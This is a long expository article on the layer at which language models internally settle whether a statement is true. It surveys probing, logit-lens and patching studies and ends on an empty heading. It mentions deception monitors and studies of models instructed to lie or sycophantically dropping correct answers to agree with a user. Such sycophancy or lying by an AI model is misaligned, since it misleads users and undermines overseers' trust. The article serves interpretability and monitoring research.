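# When During a Forward Pass a Language Model Settles Whether a Claim Is True

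## What a forward pass is and what "settled" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In one forward pass, it runs the text through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers can save the numbers inside an open model at any layer and often use them to tell true statements from false ones. At what layer does this internal state show that the model has sorted a claim as true or false, and does this happen at an earlier layer for a fact the model recalls than for a sum it has to compute? Engineers who build monitors, which read internal states to detect falsehood or deception, need to know this to choose which layer to read. Psychologists have studied much the same question in human readers for four decades, using electrodes on the scalp.

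Published answers to where a language model settles whether a claim is true range from the first few layers to the last quarter of the network. Part of this disagreement arises because "settled" can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

### Tokens, layers and two clocks

A typical model splits the false statement "The city of Paris is in Germany." into eight tokens, the seven words and the full stop, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The layers then update all eight vectors, one layer after another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

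Every layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, and much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update as

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

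h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The plus signs matter. A layer adds to what is already there, so the vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that 20 layers have added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer writes into it stays readable further up unless a later layer cancels it, which is one reason why a signal can turn up at a layer where nothing uses it.

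*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations for attention in these models, in which the vector at position i depends only on positions 1 to i. At each of the 32 layers, the vector at "Paris" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to name Germany or France.

So two clocks run. One counts token positions and the other counts layers. On the token clock, no verdict on the claim can form before "Germany", however many layers the model has. On the layer clock, the verdict takes some number of layers to form once that word is in. (A model reading a prompt computes each layer for all positions in parallel, so the token clock tracks which words a state can draw on and has little to do with elapsed seconds.)

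*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) makes the same point with the sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia", where nothing before "Latvia" can carry a truth signal. A model may well predict "France" as the next word after "The city of Paris is in", but there is not yet a finished claim to judge. The paper reports that common truth detectors nonetheless gave confident labels to tokens such as "the", "city" and "of".

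Most studies read the vector at the final full stop. The usual reason, given by Poulis and colleagues, is that one-way attention lets this position gather information from the whole sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that the signal may arise at the deciding word and be lost by the end of the sentence. In either case, a settling layer is specific to the position where it is measured. If the clash between Paris and Germany becomes readable at layer 9 over "Germany" and at layer 12 over the full stop, both numbers are correct.

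### Probes and AUROC

The standard tool for finding a verdict is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property off the vectors of one layer. Poulis and colleagues took 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and saved the full-stop vector at every layer. They subtracted the average training vector, so that zero sits in the middle of the cloud of points. Then, separately for each layer, they fitted this formula on 70% of the statements:

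p = sigmoid(w·h)

Here h is the centred vector and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results to give z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps z to a value between 0 and 1, which is p, the probe's score for "true". With two numbers in each list instead of 4,096, say w = (2, −1) and h = (0.5, −0.4), z is 1.4 and p is about 0.80. Geometrically, w points from the false side of the cloud to the true side, so the literature calls it a truth direction.

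A cruder way to get such a direction is to subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) did in *The Geometry of Truth*. In the larger models they tested, this direction classified statements about as well as a fitted probe did. In seven of eight comparisons, it also had more influence on the models' answers than the probe's direction did.

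Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards. AUROC also differs from accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe labels only four of the six statements correctly.

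A high score shows that the layer contains information that correlates with the labels, but that information need not be about truth. The labels also come from an atlas, not from the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model trained on no text about Bissau has not learned whether it is true. They add that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe is poor. Applying a sigmoid to a raw score does not make it a degree of belief.

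A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer falsely. They split the model's internal state into thousands of components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few recognisable parts. Of the 100 components that lined up best with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's True/False answer. Deleting 16 of the shared components flipped 13% of the answers. Deleting the same number of components that lined up only with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe was partly reading information that the model's answer hardly depended on.

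### The logit lens and activation patching

Normally only the last layer's vector goes through the unembedding, the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens also applies this matrix to a middle layer's vector. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) writes the scores at layer ℓ as W·LN(h), where h is the layer's vector, W is the unembedding matrix, and LN is the model's final rescaling step. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to make such tools usable by non-experts, describes the result as the prediction the model would make if it had to give its output at that layer.

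The logit lens reveals little about a bare statement, because the token after a full stop usually begins another sentence. Researchers have to add a prompt such as "This statement is:" and compare the scores of TRUE and FALSE at the last position. Even then, the top token at layer 10 may be replaced in a later layer, and information that later layers use may never appear as a likely token. The lens is least reliable in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the thousand most frequent fill the top ranks there, most likely because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer.

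Both tools only read. Activation patching intervenes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure, which for the Paris sentence goes like this:

1. Run "The city of Paris is in France. This statement is:" and save the internal states.
2. Run the same prompt with "Germany", but overwrite one vector, say the one over the full stop at layer 15, with its saved counterpart.
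3. Check whether the next token moves from FALSE towards TRUE.
4. Repeat for every position and layer.

Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of sweep on LLaMA-2-13B, using the statement that Chicago is in Canada and a matching one about Toronto. States in three places changed the answer: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its punctuation, and at the last position, where the unembedding already produces words like "true". They interpreted the middle group as holding the verdict, which is the best evidence for reading the verdict from the state over the full stop. However, in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop played this role for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

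A successful patch shows that a state affects the output, which neither a probe nor the lens can show, but it does not show what the state contains. For example, replacing the vector over "Germany" with the one over "France" before the first layer will flip the answer, but only because it swaps one word for the other. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that each result holds only for the difference between the two chosen prompts. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. A patch without effect is weak evidence, because backup components sometimes take over. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

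### Four senses of "settled"

In the weakest sense, a claim is settled at a layer when its verdict is decodable there, meaning that a probe can distinguish true claims from false ones. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B settles simple statements about cities at around layer 4, according to Poulis and colleagues. Decodability doesn't show what later layers do with the signal.

A stricter standard requires the truth direction to be stable across layers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Poulis and colleagues compared the probes of every pair of layers and found that, for simple facts, the early directions differ widely while the late ones resemble each other. Two layers can thus both score near 1.0 on AUROC even though a probe trained on one fails on the other. Stability matters for any claim that the late signal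 is the same as the early one.

"Settled" can also mean that changing the model's verdict would change its output. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues learned a truth direction at each layer, erased it from the model's state and counted how often a truthful Yes or No turned into the wrong answer. The count rose steeply between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers and fell again in the very last ones. The verdict therefore affects the output over a limited range of layers, presumably because the answer has already taken shape by the end.

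Finally, "settled" can mean that the output is fixed. Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the logit lens to four-option multiple-choice questions and looked for the layer where the option that eventually wins makes its largest average jump in rank. They found it at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 23 on one of four question sets), at layer 25 in Qwen3-4B and at layer 32 of 40 in IBM's Granite. Before that layer, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's output was nearly fixed from that layer on, with the eventual winner's average rank between 1.01 and 1.09. On three of the four question sets, Llama's accuracy rose by another 14 to 17 points after the largest jump, so many of its answers were still changing.

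Different measurements can give different layers for when one model settles one claim, as in this example with invented numbers. A 32-layer model is given the prompt "The city of Paris is in Germany. This statement is:". At layer 5, a probe on the full stop classifies the claim as false. The direction that separates true from false is still changing between layers, and the layer 12 probe is the first that also classifies the claim correctly at every later layer. Replacing the full-stop vector with the one from the France version has no effect at layer 12, because later layers can still draw on the token "Germany" itself. At layer 16, the same replacement flips the answer to TRUE. At the last position, the lead switches between TRUE and FALSE until layer 24, and FALSE stays ahead from there. Four laboratories could therefore correctly report layers 5, 12, 16 and 24, or 16%, 38%, 50% and 75%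 of depth.

Gaps this wide can occur in real models. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe read expertise best at layer 8, but altering the representation there had almost no effect on the state at the end of the stack (0.01 on a scale where 1 is full effect). At layer 36, the effect was 0.86. The study used 28 synthetic dialogues and tested expertise rather than truth, so it leaves open whether truth has a similar gap.

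Every onset layer also depends on a threshold. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026), a study of how models recall facts, counted an intervention as working from the first layer where its success rate passed 0.4 and stayed above 0.4 at the next layer tested. One onset in Llama-3-8B fell at layer 10 by this rule, but at layer 4 with a threshold of 0.2 and at layer 14 with a threshold of 0.5.

### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

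Studies of "truthfulness" also differ in what they label. Some ask whether a statement in the input is true. Others ask whether the answer the model is about to give is correct. Put "The city of Paris is in Germany" to a model and the two come apart at once:

| Statement | Model's answer | Is the statement true? | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | TRUE | Yes | Yes |
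| Paris is in France | FALSE | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Germany | TRUE | No | No |
| Paris is in Germany | FALSE | No | Yes |

If a model answers TRUE to every claim, the last two columns are identical, and if it answers FALSE to every claim, they are opposite. A probe trained on one column can therefore score very well or very badly on the other because of how the model tends to answer.

Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of statements and explicitly exclude question answering, deception and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), often cited alongside them, trains its probes on the last token of a question joined to an answer, so its "truthfulness" is a property of answers. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) deliberately separates the truth of a claim from the correctness of a model's answer. It has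 a model judge whether a program works, then trains two probes on the same internal state, one to predict whether the program is correct and the other to predict whether the model's verdict is correct.

The model's output is a third quantity. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues used the model's own Yes or No answers as the labels for their directions, which is harmless on easy statements, where the model almost never errs. On harder material, the internal signal and the output diverge. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes were often more accurate than the model's own answers, but in many cases only because the probes were better calibrated where the model was uncertain. A probe's higher accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model internally represents the truth but outputs something else.

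This distinction affects when the model can reach a verdict. Whether the Paris sentence is true depends only on the sentence, so the model has all it needs at "Germany". Whether the model's own answer is correct depends on an answer that may not form until a much later layer, or several tokens later. A probe for answer correctness may still score well at an early layer by detecting how obscure or difficult the question is, but that score would reflect difficulty and wouldn't show when the model reaches any verdict.

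## The view that a general truth signal forms by the middle layers

On one influential account, a capable enough language model forms a general truth signal before or around its middle layers. The signal separates true statements from false ones whether they concern cities, Spanish words or numbers, and later layers use it to produce an answer. Earlier layers, on this account, mostly represent words and associations between them. Supporting the account requires finding a direction in the model's activations that still separates true from false statements when the topic or sentence type changes, and showing that this direction affects the model's output.

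### Clusters, transfer and intervention

The case for this view begins with simple test statements that Marks and Tegmark built in 2023. Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", so they might have learned something that merely correlates with truth. Each of the new test sets used one template on one topic. The topics included the locations of cities ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Further sets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". The facts were easy, so a failure would be evidence about the representation rather than about gaps in the model's knowledge.

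For LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, they read the state over the full stop at layer 15. This was the highest layer in the middle group of states that had changed the model's answer in their patching experiment. They applied principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, true and false statements formed separate clusters, although no prompt had asked the model about truth. The clusters were absent in the earliest layers and emerged rapidly in the early-middle ones, but they appeared in later layers for two-part statements.

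Negated statements can test whether the clusters only separate likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks France as the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated city statements and −0.89 across the negated Spanish ones. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of this kind. By contrast, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models, a result that shared vocabulary can hardly explain.

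The intervention used the same directions. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it would turn the average false state into the average true state, as the probe scored them. They added it to the states over the end of a false Spanish statement and measured D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE as the next token:

effect = (D after adding − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

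An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. Adding a difference-of-averages direction learned from city statements and their negations to false statements about Spanish vocabulary had an effect of 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. Subtracting it from true statements had a larger effect, at 0.97 and 0.95.

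A direction learned from likely and unlikely text containing no facts had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, which fits this view poorly. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish set used for the test, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The intervention shows that states in this region control the answer, but the evidence that they carry truth rather than plausibility comes mainly from the probes' transfer to negated statements.

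### Negation and the second direction

Negation also complicated the idea of a single truth direction. Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements together with their negations at successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements was opposite to that for negated ones, so true negated statements lay on the same side as false affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. They suggested that early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated, for example, but "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false.

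Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described this pattern with two directions. In simplified form, the state for a statement is

h = μ + τ·g + τ·p·q

where μ is the average state, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction. The vector q also separates true from false, but its sign flips under negation.

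The formula explains why probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. True and false statements differ along g + q when affirmative and along g − q when negated. The dot product of these two directions is |g|² − |q|², so a probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones when g is longer than q, performs at chance when they are equally long, and ranks false statements above true ones when q is longer. The three stages that Marks and Tegmark plotted would appear if q shrank relative to g from layer to layer, in which case both directions would matter only at a transitional stage.

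The practical remedy is to train on both polarities, so that q averages out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's implementation of the resulting classifier fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, reduces each state to its coordinates along the two directions, and fits a sigmoid to those coordinates. The two-dimensional structure appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Bürger and colleagues reported that a classifier of this type, though trained on short factual statements, was right in 93.8% of cases on 52 more realistic scenarios in which a model lied. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that g might still be a combination of other features rather than an elementary one, a possibility that no finite set of tests could exclude.

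### The layers where the signal is strongest

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the vague term "early-middle" with specific layer numbers. At each layer, they divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them. The ratio is high when the two group averages lie far apart and each group is compact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at layer 12, counting from 0. The best layer for reading the signal in Llama-3.1-70B was 33. The older Llama-2-7B had a clear peak only for Spanish translations.

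A probe with thousands of weights can sometimes find a pattern in noise. To test for this, Bao and colleagues replaced all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same four kinds of probe on statements about animals. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure found in the original model came from its training rather than from the probes.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Success meant any AUROC above 0.5, which is a lenient threshold, but Marks and Tegmark had likewise found that probes generalized better in the larger LLaMA-2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also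 worked on pairs joined with "and" or "or", and on three topics they did notably better with "and".

These results concern whole layers, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for individual units, which are single numbers inside the attention and MLP parts of a layer. They gave six models a correct and an incorrect answer to choose between for questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. They scored each unit by moving its value in small steps from a baseline to its actual level and adding up the effect on the probability of each answer, then kept the units that consistently favoured the correct one. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting just 37 of these units to zero cut accuracy from 62% to 43%, while doing the same to 37 random units made no difference. The units clustered in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later layers.

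That is causal evidence, but it concerns choosing answers rather than judging statements. A unit that helps the model output the right option letter would pass the same test, which might explain the later group. Guessing would give 50%, so the drop to 43% means that silencing the units did more than remove information about truth. In OLMo-2-7B, which scored only 51% before any units were silenced, silencing 655 of them lowered the score by less than 1.5 points.

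A general signal should also persist when the surrounding text changes. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) prompted four models to support or refute a statement, either on its own or after a relevant passage such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, they subtracted the state that led to a false response from the one that led to a true response. They then measured the angle between the "truth vectors" obtained with and without the passage. In early layers the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, as unrelated directions are in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it began to fall at layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum between layers 20 and 25. In three of the four models, the angle grew again in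 later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

The angle is weaker evidence about truth than its name suggests. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the same curve could come from a direction that separates supporting from refuting, regardless of the facts. Adarsh and colleagues also trained separate probes to classify truth, and these provide better support. Their accuracy was usually low in early layers and often peaked in the middle ones.

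| Work | Model | Layer picked out by | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | Highest full-stop state in the causal middle group | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Greatest separation relative to scatter | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Greatest separation relative to scatter | 33 of 80 | 41% |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Smallest angle with and without context | About 15 of 32 | 47% |
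| Adarsh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B | Smallest angle with and without context | 20–25 of 36 | 56–69% |

Four of the five rows in the table show a peak between 38% and 47% of depth, although the criteria differ. All four are for Llama models, and the two small models from other families peak later. A peak at 38% shows that the signal has formed by then, but it could have become readable well before.

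### Why training would produce a truth signal

A base language model is trained to predict the next token, not to label statements as true or false, and plenty of its training text is false. So it isn't obvious why the model would represent whether a statement is true at all.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat. In a corpus of news articles with factuality labels, about 2% of the events mentioned with certainty had not happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

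They built a miniature world to calculate the benefit. Every text has four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8. A model that knows all the facts but ignores whether the first pair was true has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80% every time. A model that checks the first pair can be nearly certain after a true one and spread its bets after a false one. With a very large number of possible attributes, the check saves

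H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1−ρ)·log₂(1−ρ)

bits on each prediction of the second attribute. That is 0.72 bits for ρ = 0.8. The saving reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the texts are true and shrinks to 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A model with a single attention layer and no MLP was enough to learn the check. With "capital of France" followed by "Rome", it works roughly like this:

1. For the subject, the layer adds the recalled attribute, Paris, and subtracts the subject, France.
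2. For the stated attribute, it adds the subject to which that attribute belongs, Italy, and subtracts the attribute itself, Rome.
3. Attention combines these contributions. After "Rome" all four remain: Paris − France + Italy − Rome. After "Paris" they would cancel: Paris − France + France − Paris.
4. A normalisation step then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length.

The last step, normalisation, turns a difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose the four contributions each have length 1 and lie at right angles, and the rest of the vector also has length 1. After a false pair, the total length is √5, so rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector to 1/√5, or about 0.45. After a true pair, the rest keeps its full length of 1. A linear probe can detect this difference, but Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could separate the two cases in their model without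 the normalisation. The same rescaling also makes the model's next prediction sharper after a true pair, so the signal helps with prediction.

Learning went through two phases. In a version with 512 subjects, trainable embeddings and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training text, but it still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first pair. A linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 batches, quite abruptly, and the model became less confident after falsehoods at about the same time. Small transformers with MLPs, trained on short English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, learned in the same two phases. When every training text was true, the fully trainable model never developed the signal.

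These phases occur during training, not during a forward pass, and a one-layer model can't show at what depth a larger model settles whether a claim is true. But the mechanism compares a recalled attribute with the stated one, so recall has to come first. If large models do something similar, they should settle a simple factual claim after recalling the attribute, whichever layer that happens in.

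Ravfogel and colleagues checked two predictions on Llama-3-8B. The correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between true and false states at layer 11, where a probe classified best, raised the probability of the correct ending again. They call their mechanism one possible route and probably not the only one. In their miniature world, "true" means only "most frequent in the training text", so a popular misconception would count as true.

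### One truth signal or several

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) states the main objection to a general truth signal in its title. If probes trained on different tasks point at right angles to each other, they would seem to detect different things. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that conversation format matters too, since truth directions carried over well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

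Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised directions coexist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They chose layer 33 of 80 for this transfer, the same depth at which Bao and colleagues found the best separation in Llama-3.1-70B.

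Ying and colleagues also explain how probes at near right angles can agree. Cosine similarity counts all 8,192 dimensions of the state equally, but the states in these datasets vary along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions where the states don't vary and still rank the statements in the same order. When the researchers weighted each direction by how much the data vary along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% without the weighting. Right angles between probes are therefore poor evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

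The transfer did break down on two kinds of lying, where AUROC fell to about 0.55. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies because they violated the instruction. Both sets measure honesty towards a user or an instruction more than the truth of a sentence, so a truth probe could fail on them even if the truth signal were intact. But this doesn't fully explain the 0.55 on the second set. Its labels are reversed, so a probe that still read literal truth perfectly would score close to 0. The instruction must have disturbed the signal or moved it to a direction the probe did not cover.

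A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had similarly argued for training on many datasets, using more than 40. But finding a direction that works on every dataset doesn't show that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues first extracted general directions and removed them from the states, then found further directions that each worked for one domain and were close to chance on the others. They added each type of direction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the joint probe adds up several specialised signals and that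 only those signals affect the output. The test was not entirely fair to the general direction, since its training data included flattery of users and the questions were purely factual.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of this view. By about 40% of the way through their layers, capable models have a direction that separates true short factual statements from false ones across topics and, in the better models, across negation. Interventions at that depth can change the answer. The claim that this direction is the model's single truth signal is harder to defend, because specialised directions are present at the same layer and seem to have more influence.

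## The view that timing depends on what must be computed

Nearly all the evidence for a truth signal in the middle layers comes from short statements of well-known facts. A model can check "The city of Paris is in France" by recalling one fact, which makes it a retrieval claim. "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" is an inferential claim, because checking it requires an intermediate result, 52, that appears nowhere in the text. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth signal for simple facts appears within the first few layers, while the signal for sums and counts appears much later and is often weaker. If they are right, the layer at which a model settles a claim depends on how much computation it takes to check the claim.

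### Nine tasks, from recall to arithmetic

The test material consists of nine sets of statements, half of them true. Six concern cities and three are equations.

| Task | What checking requires | A true statement of this type | When a probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early |
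| F2 | Two facts | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Osaka is in Japan. | Early to middle |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan: Osaka, Kyoto. | Early to middle |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan: Osaka, Paris, Kyoto, Boston, Athens. | Late, imperfectly |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan and 1 in Peru: Osaka, Lima, Kyoto, Paris, Boston, Athens. | Late, imperfectly |
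| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late, imperfectly |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Late, imperfectly |

All six city tasks use the same city locations, so a failure on F5 is unlikely to come from a lack of geographic knowledge. The equations use whole numbers from 1 to 99. The result stated in a false equation is at most 10 above or below the correct one, so its size doesn't reveal that the equation is false.

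Poulis and colleagues ran these statements through two Llama and two Gemma models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters and trained a separate full-stop probe for each task at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe for simple city facts was nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. The probes for the other tasks up to F3 caught up by the middle layers. The signal for equations started much later and kept growing through the late layers, and the signal for the counts in F4 and F5 was similar.

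### Why the verdict on a sum comes late

The model settles arithmetic claims late partly because it doesn't have the result any earlier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B unfinished equations such as "226 − 68 =" and trained probes to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16. From that layer on, the MLPs produce the answer by combining many rough rules. For example, one unit in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

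In a finished equation, the full stop comes after the equals sign, and attention at each layer can read earlier positions only as the previous layer left them. If the correct result first appears at layer 16, the state at the full stop can't use it before layer 17. A model that checks a sum by first working out the answer then can't classify the equation as true or false in the first half of its layers.

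After computing the result, the model must also compare it with the stated answer before a linear probe can detect whether the statement is true. Suppose that the state over the full stop contains both the correct result and the stated answer, each readable by a linear probe. A probe can then subtract the stated answer from the result. For 37 + 15, the difference is 0 if the statement says 52, 3 if it says 49 and −6 if it says 58. The true statement's score falls between those of the two false ones. Because the errors go equally often in both directions, a true statement outscores a false one only half the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A linear probe can do better only after the model has taken a further nonlinear step to represent whether the difference is zero. The late curves show when this comparison happens, and the sum itself may have been available some layers earlier.

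A model doesn't always work out a sum before checking it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied short word problems in which the result appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, attention heads in the lower and middle layers compared the two stated numbers digit by digit. The models could usually detect a mismatch. But when both places contained the same wrong number, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of the test pairs correctly, although it completed every equation correctly when it had to supply the result itself. The model's own result became readable only in higher layers, after the check. Adding the state from layer 22 to the layer 1 state at the next digit raised accuracy by around 81 percentage points.

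A model can thus reach a verdict on an arithmetic claim in its middle layers if the text contains something it can compare with less computation. The equations that Poulis and colleagues used contain no second copy of the answer, which may be why no middle-layer verdict appeared. The depth of the verdict seems to depend on the computation the model performs, which can be simpler than the one the claim appears to require.

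### Why two cities are easier than three

The two-city counting statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan: Osaka, Kyoto" means only that both cities are in Japan, so the model can treat it like the two-fact statements in F2, and the layer curves for the two tasks look alike. Poulis and colleagues checked this by lengthening the list one city at a time. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then changed little with four and five. They conclude that real counting starts at three cities and makes the signal late and weak.

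The break at three may have another cause. With two cities, "exactly 2" is the highest possible count, so a probe only has to add up the signals for "this one is in Japan" and check whether the total is high. With three cities, the statement is false if only one city is in Japan and also if all three are. The true cases then lie between the false ones, as they do for sums, so a high total no longer shows that the statement is true. The count may therefore be present in the state all along, and the obstacle may be matching it to the stated number.

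Evidence from another counting task makes this plausible. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many items a bracketed list contained. The lists had 3 to 15 items, and the models answered between 30% and 89% of them correctly. A linear probe on the last layer, at the position where the model was about to answer, recovered the correct number for at least 92% of the lists in every model. It also recovered the correct number for 85% to 96% of the lists that a model had got wrong. These prompts asked for the number outright and involved no geography, so the result may not carry over to F4. It does show that a count can be linearly readable in a model that fails to use it properly. A probe trained only to separate true from false counting statements would miss the count.

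### Whether "early" means layer 4 or the middle layers

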